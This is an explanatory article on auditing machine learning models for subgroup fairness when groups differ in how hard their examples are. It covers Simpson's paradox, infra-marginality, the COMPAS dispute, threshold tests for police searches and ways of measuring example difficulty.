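# Evaluating subgroup fairness when groups differ in how hard their examples are

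## Subgroup error rates and the problem of unequal difficulty

A subgroup audit tests whether a machine learning model works as well for some groups of people as for others. An evaluator runs the model on examples with known right answers and counts the mistakes for each group, usually defined by sex, race or age. Researchers often call this a disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) avoids the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination that has agreed roles and covers procedures and documentation as well as outputs. Many people use the word more loosely, for any comparison of errors by group.

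Evaluators count errors separately for each group because an overall figure can hide a complete failure on one of them. Barocas and colleagues imagine a test set with 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. A model that gets all of the 90 right and all of the 10 wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%.

Audits have found large gaps in subgroup error rates. British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs to identify people in CCTV or phone images. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm behind these searches. According to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the results, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives false match rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian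 subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, with 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

### The rates in an audit

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a test of neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each sex, the test used 250 cases with pneumonia and 250 without.

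| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged (correct) | 205 | 200 |
| Pneumonia, missed (wrong) | 45 | 50 |
| No pneumonia, cleared (correct) | 195 | 177 |
| No pneumonia, flagged (wrong) | 55 | 73 |

The subgroup error rate, or raw rate, is the unadjusted share of a group's test examples that the model gets wrong. It is 20% for men (100 out of 500) and 24.6% for women (123 out of 500).

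Two narrower rates separate the kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model flags as positive, here 22% for men and 29% for women. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses, here 18% for men and 20% for women. The gap in false positive rates is just large enough to distinguish from noise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 14.5 percentage points. The interval for the gap in false negative rates includes zero. *Common fairness metrics*, in the guide to the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, uses the term "equalized odds" for the requirement that both rates be equal across groups.

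The base rate is the share of a group that truly belongs to the positive class. In the X-ray test it is 50% for both sexes, because the researchers built the test set that way. It matters because the raw rate is a blend of the two narrower rates, with the base rate setting the proportions:

$$\text{error rate} = b \times \text{FNR} + (1-b) \times \text{FPR}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. If only one patient in ten had pneumonia and the detector behaved exactly as before, the raw rates would be 21.6% for men and 28.3% for women, and the gap would grow from 4.6 points to 6.7.

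Combining all errors into one rate can also completely hide a difference between groups. In an example from *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), two groups each have a total error rate of 15%, but one group's errors are all false alarms on routine cases, while the other's are all missed emergencies.

Calibration applies to models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. A model is calibrated if, for every score $p$, the outcome occurs in a fraction $p$ of the cases with that score. For example, 70% of people who score 0.7 turn out positive. A model can be calibrated in every group and still have unequal error rates. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for over 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic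 fairness*, a paper on regulation, recounts ProPublica's finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled high-risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to be wrongly labelled low-risk. But later analyses, cited in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), found that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

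### When one group has more of the hard cases

None of these rates accounts for how hard the cases were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes the same problem in baseball. Batters appear to strike out more often than they used to, even though they have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones. This is probably because pitchers now throw more of the difficult ones.

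An example's difficulty is how likely a classifier is to get it wrong, as judged by a stated standard such as a pool of other models, a panel of human judges or the best possible predictor. The choice of standard matters a good deal, but suppose for now that everyone agrees on which examples are easy and which are hard. A stratum is a set of examples of about the same difficulty, and a group's difficulty mix is the distribution of difficulty among its examples.

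Now take a model that errs on 5% of easy examples and 30% of hard ones, whichever group they come from. Group A's examples are 80% easy and group B's are 40% easy. With 1,000 people in each group, the count comes out like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy examples | 800 | 400 |
| Errors on easy examples | 40 (5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Hard examples | 200 | 600 |
| Errors on hard examples | 60 (30%) | 180 (30%) |
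| All errors | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |

Group B's raw error rate is double group A's only because a larger share of B's examples are hard. On examples of the same difficulty, the model is equally accurate for both groups.

The mix of easy and hard examples can also hide a real difference between groups. Suppose only 40% of group A's examples are easy, and the model still errs on 5% of its easy examples and 30% of its hard ones. Group B's examples are 80% easy, but the model errs on 12% of the easy ones and 52% of the hard ones. Both groups then have an overall error rate of 20%.

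| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy examples | 400 | 800 |
| Errors on easy examples | 20 (5%) | 96 (12%) |
| Hard examples | 600 | 200 |
| Errors on hard examples | 180 (30%) | 104 (52%) |
| All errors | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

The model has a higher error rate for group B than for group A in both difficulty strata, and on easy examples B's rate is more than twice A's. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would miss this, because B's larger share of easy examples makes the overall rates equal. With A's mix of examples, B's overall error rate would be 36%.

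Both tables follow from one identity. If $p_g(s)$ is the share of group $g$'s examples in stratum $s$, and $e_g(s)$ is the model's error rate on them, then the group's raw rate is

$$e_g = \sum_s p_g(s)\, e_g(s)$$

The $p$ terms describe the people and their circumstances, and the $e$ terms describe how the model performs on them. A raw rate combines both into a single number, so it does not determine the $e$ terms.

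### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into parts makes an association appear, vanish or reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several varieties, and the two tables above show two of them. A gap in the total with no gap in any stratum is called Yule's association paradox. In the encyclopedia's example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with headaches, but the link disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before. Equality in the total with a gap in every stratum is the pattern in the table that E. H. Simpson published in 1951. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, but treated patients recover more often among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%).

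A well-known real case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which together admitted 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. The gap mostly disappears within departments. Four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, one of them by 82% to 62%, and the other two admitted men at a rate three or four points higher. Men and women differed in where they applied, with about half of the men but only 7% of the women choosing the two departments that admitted most of their applicants. Choice of department affects the overall admission rates here in the same way that difficulty affects subgroup error rates in an audit.

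A reversal like this can happen only if the groups differ in their difficulty mix and error rates differ between strata. If both groups have the same mix, a model that does worse for B in every stratum will also do worse for B overall. A group's raw error rate always lies between its lowest and highest stratum rates, so if B's error rate on easy examples were above A's rate on hard ones, B's raw rate would be higher than A's whatever the mix.

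How often this happens in practice is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put the chance of a full reversal below 3%, but notes that this figure depends on assumptions about how the data arise. Audit data don't arise at random, since groups that differ in health, income or schooling may well differ in their difficulty mix for the same reasons. Even without a reversal, a raw gap can mislead by being larger or smaller than the gap in every stratum.

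*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. It found no such spillover when all the test questions were pooled. When the questions were separated by context, it found significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. As in the second table, the problem shows only when the results are broken down.

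### Two questions an audit may be asking

Whether to look at the total or the strata depends on what the auditor wants to know. The auditor can use the total to measure how many errors a group suffers, and the strata to check whether the model treats similar cases alike.

The raw error rate is the right figure for measuring how many errors a group suffers. In the first table, the model gets 200 people wrong in group B and 100 in group A, and a wrong diagnosis is no less harmful to a person because the case was hard. A hospital budgeting for follow-up scans for women with false alarms needs the 73 from the X-ray test, but doesn't need to know what explains it. The raw rate is nearly useless for judging whether the model treats similar cases alike unless it is broken down by stratum, as both invented examples show. Methods that adjust for difficulty address this second question by comparing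 groups at equal difficulty or calculating what their error rates would be if they had the same mix of easy and hard cases.

Barocas and colleagues make a related distinction between evaluations meant to show that a disparity exists, such as the American Civil Liberties Union's test of Amazon's Rekognition, and evaluations meant to find its causes, such as a study of why commercial speech recognition makes more errors for Black people than for white people. Elsewhere they warn that results are hard to interpret when the groups also differ in some other factor that affects performance. One of their examples is a 2019 evaluation of commercial face-recognition systems by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which the systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST's report noted that the reason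 might be the time between the two photographs, which differed from group to group. If so, the Asian people in the test still had more failed matches, but this would not show that the systems were worse at matching Asian faces, since photographs taken further apart are presumably harder to match for anyone. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that some demographic gaps persist in NIST's latest results.

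Some auditors do think of a gap in raw rates as a fault in the model by definition. That is hard to maintain. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently on groups whose data differ, however large and representative the dataset. They also give the question about like cases a precise form. Let $A$ be the group, $R$ the model's score, $Y$ the true outcome and $V$ some third variable. Then $V$ explains a performance gap if

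$$\{R, Y\} \perp A \mid V$$

that is, if among cases with the same value of $V$, scores and outcomes are distributed in the same way in every group. Pfohl and colleagues recommend running comparisons that control for such a variable alongside the ordinary ones, and not in their place.

Evaluating only one stratum can miss disparities in the others. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, so an evaluator who tests only on well-lit photographs will miss the disparity. But each additional split leaves fewer cases in each cell. According to Fairlearn, trends in very small samples are hard to distinguish from chance, and with enough comparisons some group will fail by chance alone.

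An audit can report both how many errors a model makes for each group and whether it treats like cases alike. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a company's evaluation of its own model, which helps decide whether a health insurer should approve a treatment in advance. It compares the model's error rates, measured against human reviewers, with and without a control for the protocol that applied to each request. By sex, age and socioeconomic status, the differences were generally within one percentage point with or without the control, well below the five-point tolerance the evaluators had set beforehand. Both comparisons are therefore reassuring for those three attributes. For race, there were too few data to support a conclusion.

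## Why one decision rule gives groups different error rates

A model can apply one rule to everyone, using risk estimates that are right for every group, and still make mistakes more often in one group than in another. Suppose a score estimates each person's probability of being a true positive, the score is calibrated in both groups, and the rule flags everyone at 50% risk or more. To keep the arithmetic short, let there be only two scores, 20% and 60%. Half of group 1 is at each. In group 2, 80% of people are at 20% risk and the rest are at 60%. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are:

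| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At 20% risk, not flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Positives among them (missed) | 100 | 160 |
| At 60% risk, flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Negatives among them (false alarms) | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

The rule gives people at equal risk the same decision regardless of group. But it flags actual negatives three times as often in group 1 as in group 2, and it misses actual positives more than twice as often in group 2 as in group 1.

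Every false positive comes from the people at 60% risk, but the false positive rate divides by all the negatives, most of whom are at 20% risk, well below the threshold. Group 2 has more of these low-risk negatives, which lowers its false positive rate.

Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain the name in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Legal and economic ideas of fairness mostly concern whether people at the margin, near the decision threshold, face the same standard. Error rates also include people far from the threshold, so they differ whenever groups have different risk distributions, the shares of people at each level of risk. People at 60% risk are the harder cases, because the best available decision about them is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 20% for people at 20% risk. Group 1 has more of these harder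 cases, so its overall error rate is 30%, compared with 24% for group 2.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also give a hypothetical case in which a group's false positive rate improves because of something that harms the group. Suppose, with the numbers above, that police start arresting members of group 1 for minor drug offences and bring in 1,500 more people, all at 20% risk. The rule flags none of them, so false positives stay at 200 while negatives rise from 600 to 1,800. Group 1's false positive rate falls to 11%, the same as group 2's.

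A designer could also force the two rates to match by flagging only one in three of the people at 60% risk in group 1. Group 1's false negative rate would then rise from 25% to 75%, and people at the same risk would get different decisions depending on their group. In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Barman and colleagues (2019) measure the departure from a single threshold on true risk as the share of decisions that differ from the threshold's. Confusingly, they call this departure infra-marginality. In this example, a third of all decisions about group 1 would differ. In their experiments on simulated and real data, stronger constraints for group parity increased the share. The measure requires everyone's true risk, which they had to approximate on the real data with a model trained on all available features.

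### When the evidence about one group is weaker

Groups 1 and 2 have different base rates, 40% and 28%. Error rates can also differ between groups with the same base rate if the available information predicts the outcome better for one of them. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups have the outcome. In a well-documented group, the evidence splits people into two halves, one at 10% risk and the other at 70%. In a sparsely documented group, the two halves are at 35% and 45%.

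With the same threshold of 50%, the model misclassifies 20% of the well-documented group (50 missed positives and 150 false alarms per 1,000 people). It flags nobody in the sparsely documented group, so it misses all 400 positives, an error rate of 40%. Better data on the sparsely documented group could close this gap. Groups 1 and 2 would generally have different error rates even with equally good data, as long as their base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

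The false positive rate is a poor guide to which kind of gap an auditor has found. It is zero in the sparsely documented group and 25% in the well-documented one, so it is worse for the group that the model predicts better. Corbett-Davies and Goel produced the same effect with real data from Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Their risk model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender higher in 76% of pairs for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately replaced Black defendants' individual risk predictions with averages until the false positive rates matched. By that point, the model ranked only 57% of pairs correctly for Black defendants,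 compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Checking calibration would not have revealed the blurring, because an average score is calibrated for the people it is averaged over. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by postcode alone. If Black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. But if Black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, the bank can turn away creditworthy Black applicants by ignoring everything else it knows about them.

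### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over COMPAS was about these points. The tool's scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or higher as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
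| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate, as the last row of the table shows. The overall error rates, 36% and 33%, are close and played little part in the argument.

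Both sides had their figures right, and a short derivation shows how the figures fit together. Let $b$ be the base rate and $v$ the share of flagged people who are true positives. The tool correctly flags a share $b(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. For each correct flag there are $(1-v)/v$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of negatives, $1-b$, gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

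If $v$ and the false negative rate are equal across groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool produces no false positives. Suppose instead that COMPAS had the same error rates for both races, matching those ProPublica found for all defendants together (a 32% false positive rate and a 37% false negative rate). A flagged Black defendant would then have a 67% chance of reoffending, and a flagged white defendant a 56% chance.

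*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* proves a similar result for scores, without a threshold. It sets three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who are actually positive have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who are actually negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even with equal base rates, a score can meet the conditions without being useful, for instance by being the same for everyone. The paper also proves an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

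The gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is therefore not evidence that the tool held Black defendants to a stricter standard, because a score that meant the same thing for both races would also have produced a gap in that direction. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equal false positive rates are not part of fairness at all.

But the dispute did not show that COMPAS was fair either. A score can be calibrated and still ignore relevant information, as the bank example shows. And the data record arrests, which are only a stand-in for crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, that distorts both the base rates and the calibration check.

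COMPAS scores are calibrated by race but not by sex. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A single cut-off on the score therefore flags women at a lower actual risk than men.

ProPublica's data also contained a processing error that inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The base rates in the table are therefore probably too high. The error hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

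### Where the idea came from

Researchers encountered infra-marginality in human decisions long before they applied it to algorithms. The economist Gary Becker had proposed an "outcome test" for discrimination, which compares how often decisions turn out well for each group. For example, if minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, lenders have presumably held them to a higher standard. In 2002, the legal scholar Ian Ayres gave the first detailed account of how this test can go wrong.

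*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the flaw in outcome tests with traffic stops. Suppose each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each Black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell the low-risk drivers from the high-risk ones, and they search everyone with at least a 10% chance. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. The outcome test compares these success rates, so it suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same standard to everyone.

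The natural remedy is to compare outcomes at the threshold. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) states this as a condition on classifiers. Among people whose score is exactly at the threshold, the outcome must be equally common in every group. Someone auditing an algorithm can check this, at least roughly, because the scores are recorded, but someone studying police searches usually can't, because nobody records how suspicious each driver looked.

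Simoiu and colleagues therefore built a "threshold test" that infers the standard officers apply. In their model, the evidence at each stop gives the officer a probability that the driver has contraband. The officer searches if that probability exceeds a threshold for the driver's race in that police department, and the search succeeds with that same probability. Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the average probability, its spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates (the search rate and the success rate), so the researchers assumed that the average and the spread each combine one effect of race with one effect of department. With four races and 100 departments, this reduces the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates.

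They ran the test on 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Inferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Searches of Black and white drivers succeeded at nearly the same rate, but the inferred thresholds suggest that officers searched Black drivers at less than half the level of suspicion they required for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests discrimination, but the inferred threshold is close to the one for white drivers.

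In Raleigh, the two tests gave opposite results. Searches found contraband on 16% of Black drivers and 13% of white drivers, which by Becker's logic means bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated a search threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the threshold test is more likely to be right, partly because stops of Black drivers more often led to searches based on contraband the officer thought was visible, which would make guilt easier to spot. They concede that it is hard to know for sure.

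The test passed a sensible check, in which the researchers replaced race with the day of the week or the season and found that the thresholds barely differed. But it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the risk distributions. The data also do not record which offence officers suspected. If officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched Black and Hispanic drivers, they might have had a legitimate reason for using a lower threshold. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) presents a faster version of the method, which researchers have used on tens of millions of stops across the United States.

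### Equal noise, unequal error

Error can differ between groups even when there is no threshold and the data on both groups are equally good. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show this for linear regression, which predicts a number with a straight-line formula. They assume unlimited data, correct outcomes and one true formula for everyone. The only flaw in the data is random noise in the inputs, with the same amount for every person.

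In one example, the task is to predict a student's knowledge from a test score, which equals knowledge plus luck. Two thirds of the students belong to a group whose knowledge has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The rest belong to a group with an average of 4 and a variance of 1. Luck has an average of zero and a variance of 1 in both groups. Because part of any high score is probably luck, the best straight line gives predictions closer to the overall average of 2 than the scores themselves are. Its slope is 8/11, whereas it would be 1 if luck didn't affect scores.

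This pull causes larger errors in the smaller group because that group's average is further from the overall average. On average, the line predicts 3.45 for the smaller group, whose true average is 4, and 1.27 for the larger group, whose true average is 1. The mean squared error is 0.90 in the smaller group and 0.64 in the larger. Khani and Liang prove that the gap depends on the amount of noise and on how much the groups differ in average, variance and size.

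Telling the model which group each student belongs to removes the average over- and under-prediction, but two students from different groups with identical knowledge would then get predictions 1.8 points apart. Khani and Liang call the gap between group averages statistical loss discrepancy, and the gap between otherwise identical individuals counterfactual loss discrepancy. In their setting, adding group information reduces the first and increases the second.

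Their proofs cover only linear models and noise that is independent of everything else. They also added noise to three real datasets that did not fit these assumptions. The gap in squared error grew with the noise in data on crime rates in US communities, where the groups differed a lot by race, but not in data on law students divided by sex, where the two groups had similar distributions. So an auditor who finds a larger error for one group can't infer that somebody collected worse data on it. More data of the same quality would not close such a gap, though repeated measurements could help designers estimate the noise and correct for it.

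### What outcome and error rates can still show

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, address the outcome test's flaws by combining it with the benchmark test, which is also flawed and compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. In lending, their "robust outcome test" indicates discrimination against a group only if lenders approve its applicants less often and those approved repay more often.

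The two tests are safer together because, if lenders don't hold group B to a higher bar than group A, at least one test won't give a false alarm. If B's applicants are generally better risks than A's, lenders will approve them at least as often, so the approval rates won't suggest bias against B. If B's applicants are generally worse risks, the approved ones will repay no more often than A's, so the repayment rates won't suggest bias against B.

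To make "generally better" precise, Gaebler and Goel use the monotone likelihood ratio property, which holds when the share of one group at a given risk, divided by the share of the other group at that risk, only rises or only falls as risk increases. They found that this held approximately in data on loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. In simulations based on these data, the robust test was nearly always right when it reported discrimination.

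They then applied it to 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022. The test indicates possible discrimination when officers search one group more often than another and with less success. It suggested discrimination against Black people in 33 of 56 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most earlier research.

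The robust test can fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other. Simoiu and colleagues had already constructed such a case. Officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and succeed in 39% and 44% of those searches, so both tests suggest bias against red drivers. The figures fit search thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would be bias against red drivers. They fit equally well with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would be bias against blue drivers, whose guilt or innocence is easier to tell. Gaebler and Goel note in their *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that two normal distributions have the required property only if their variances are equal. This limitation is awkward for an audit, since the auditor may suspect that information is unequal between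 the groups.

The test can also be inconclusive, and it doesn't measure how severe discrimination is. It is inconclusive on ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, where the tool flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones, but the flagged Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than the flagged white defendants.

Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, takes the same property and applies it to a model's scores, where an auditor can check it directly. If a higher score also means a higher outcome rate, and the same score means the same outcome rate in both groups, then the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate at every threshold that separates people at all. Camp also proves that at least one of the gaps must reach a minimum size. Writing $H$ for the group with the higher base rate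 and $L$ for the other, at least one of these holds:

$$\frac{\text{FNR}_L}{\text{FNR}_H} \ge \frac{b_H}{b_L} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\text{FPR}_H}{\text{FPR}_L} \ge \frac{1-b_L}{1-b_H}$$

COMPAS roughly meets the assumptions. For ProPublica's base rates, the two minimum ratios are about 1.3 and 1.2, and the actual ratios are 1.7 and 1.9. Fair decisions can also produce ratios above the minimum, so the excess does not by itself show bias. In the example of groups 1 and 2, the false positive rates differ by a factor of 3, although the minimum ratio is 1.2. Camp warns against using the bounds to set an expected range. The theorem does not apply if the scores are miscalibrated for one group or far more spread out in one group than in the other.

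Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, object to letting a difference in base rates excuse a gap of any size. Suppose everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending and everyone in another has a 49% chance. A threshold of 50% gives false positive rates of 100% and 0%. Menghani and colleagues think that two points of risk can't justify that. Their criterion allows a gap only in proportion to the difference in risk:

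$$\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_2 \le \lambda\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average true risks among each group's actual negatives, and group 1 has the higher risk. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the cost of a false positive plus the cost of a false negative, divided by the cost the auditor assigns to the imbalance itself. At $\lambda = 0$ the criterion requires equal false positive rates. As $\lambda$ grows, smaller and smaller differences in risk are enough for the criterion to allow any gap between those rates.

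In the opening example, the average risk among negatives is 33% in group 1 and 24% in group 2, and the false positive rates are 22 points apart. If a false positive, a false negative and the imbalance each carry a loss of one unit, $\lambda$ is 2 and the criterion allows a gap of only 18 points, so the rule fails. If the imbalance carries a loss of half a unit, $\lambda$ is 4 and the rule passes. The result depends on how much weight the auditor gives to unequal rates, which is what the two sides in the COMPAS dispute disagreed about.

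The criterion also requires the true risks. Menghani and colleagues estimate them from the same kind of data the audit uses, so biased arrest records would bias the estimates too. The criterion can also give the wrong result when one group is better documented than the other. Actual negatives in the well-documented group have an average risk of 25%, compared with 40% in the sparsely documented group. Yet the well-documented group has a false positive rate of 25%, while the other group's is zero. Under the criterion, a group whose negatives are at lower risk may not have a higher false positive rate than the other group. It would therefore indicate unjustified harm to the well-documented group at every value of $\lambda$, although the model makes half as many errors on that group.

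## What makes an example difficult, and how difficulty is measured

The tables at the start divide examples into easy and hard as if everyone agreed which were which. An auditor with real data has to decide how to divide them, and researchers use "difficulty" to mean at least four different things, all of which can apply to the same chest X-ray.

The image may not contain the answer. If two patients have X-rays that look the same and only one of them has pneumonia, any program that sees nothing but the X-ray will get one of them wrong. This is irreducible uncertainty. The best possible predictor chooses the most probable outcome $y$ given the inputs $x$, so its chance of error on a case is

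$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

For people at 60% risk, even the best possible prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong. This uncertainty is irreducible only for the inputs used, since a blood test might distinguish two patients whose inputs are otherwise identical. The probability of error is hard to measure because it can't be determined from a single case.

An X-ray can also contain the answer in a form that a particular model, or a whole pool of models, can't use. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) gives the example of encrypted text. Encrypting a sentence preserves all the information about whether its tone is positive, but a model that could classify the original will struggle with the encrypted version.

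Difficulty for people is a separate kind of difficulty, and it depends on who the people are and how much time they have. For example, a radiologist may immediately see something that a medical student misses.

Observable conditions are features that anyone can record without knowing whether a model or a person got the case right. They include blur, occlusion (something in front of the object), disease severity and sentence length. These conditions can make a case difficult, but not always. A blurred X-ray of advanced pneumonia, for example, may still be easy.

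### Scores from models

The most direct way to measure difficulty for models is to train several and see how badly they do. If $p_j(y \mid x)$ is the probability that classifier $j$ gives to the correct label, the average misclassification over a pool of $m$ classifiers is

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j(y \mid x)$$

An example's difficulty can be scored as one minus the average probability that a set of classifiers gives to its correct label. If three classifiers give that label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.4. Cook, Lalor and Abbasi (2025), in *No Simple Answer to Data Complexity*, compute this score with PyHard, a package that trains seven classifiers of different kinds. PyHard splits the data into five parts and scores each part with classifiers trained on the other four, so no classifier scores an example it was trained on.

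Training loss can measure difficulty with only one model. The loss on an example is $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, which is 0.01 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Researchers often average the loss over epochs (passes through the training data) because models tend to learn easy examples early.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often a model forgets an example. They check the model's answer each time the example comes up in training and add one to the count whenever a right answer has turned into a wrong one. An example with the record right, wrong, right, right, wrong has a count of two. An example the model never learns counts as infinitely forgotten. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 31% of the training images were never forgotten in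 any of five runs, compared with 92% for handwritten digits. The procedure scores training examples, so an auditor who wants counts for test examples must save the model's answers to them at intervals during training.

Pointwise V-information, or PVI, comes from Ethayarajh and colleagues, and V stands for a family of models. It measures how much the input helps such a model to find the correct label. The procedure is to train one model, $g'$, in the normal way and another, $g$, on the same labels with every input left blank. The second model can learn only how common each label is. On an example from outside the training set,

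$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'(y \mid x) - \log_2 g(y \mid \varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the blank input. If two labels are equally common and the normal model gives the correct one a probability of 90%, PVI is 0.85 bits. At 10% it is −2.3 bits, and the model would have done better to ignore the input. Low values mean hard examples. The value depends on the data as well as the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" could come from a set of restaurant reviews or a set of film reviews, and would probably have a different PVI in each.

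All of these scores compare the model's answer with the recorded label. The confusion score does not. Albiero, Mehta and colleagues, in *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models*, train the same network several times, average the probabilities $\bar p_k$ that the copies give to each class $k$, and compute the entropy

$$-\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

which they then average over epochs. It is high when the probability is spread over several classes, whether or not the most probable one is right.

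### Scores from people and from the data

The simplest measure of difficulty for people is annotator disagreement, the share of annotators who don't choose the most common label. If three of five annotators call a post offensive and two don't, disagreement is 40%.

*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measures an image's difficulty by how long people need to see it to recognize the object in it. An image of a household object appears on a screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image then replaces it to interrupt further processing, and the viewer picks the object from a list of 50, with no time limit. Seven people see each image at each duration, and the minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which more than half of them are right. The study collected 200,382 judgments on 4,771 images from two widely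 used datasets, and found that nearly 90% of models' measured performance came from images that are easy for people.

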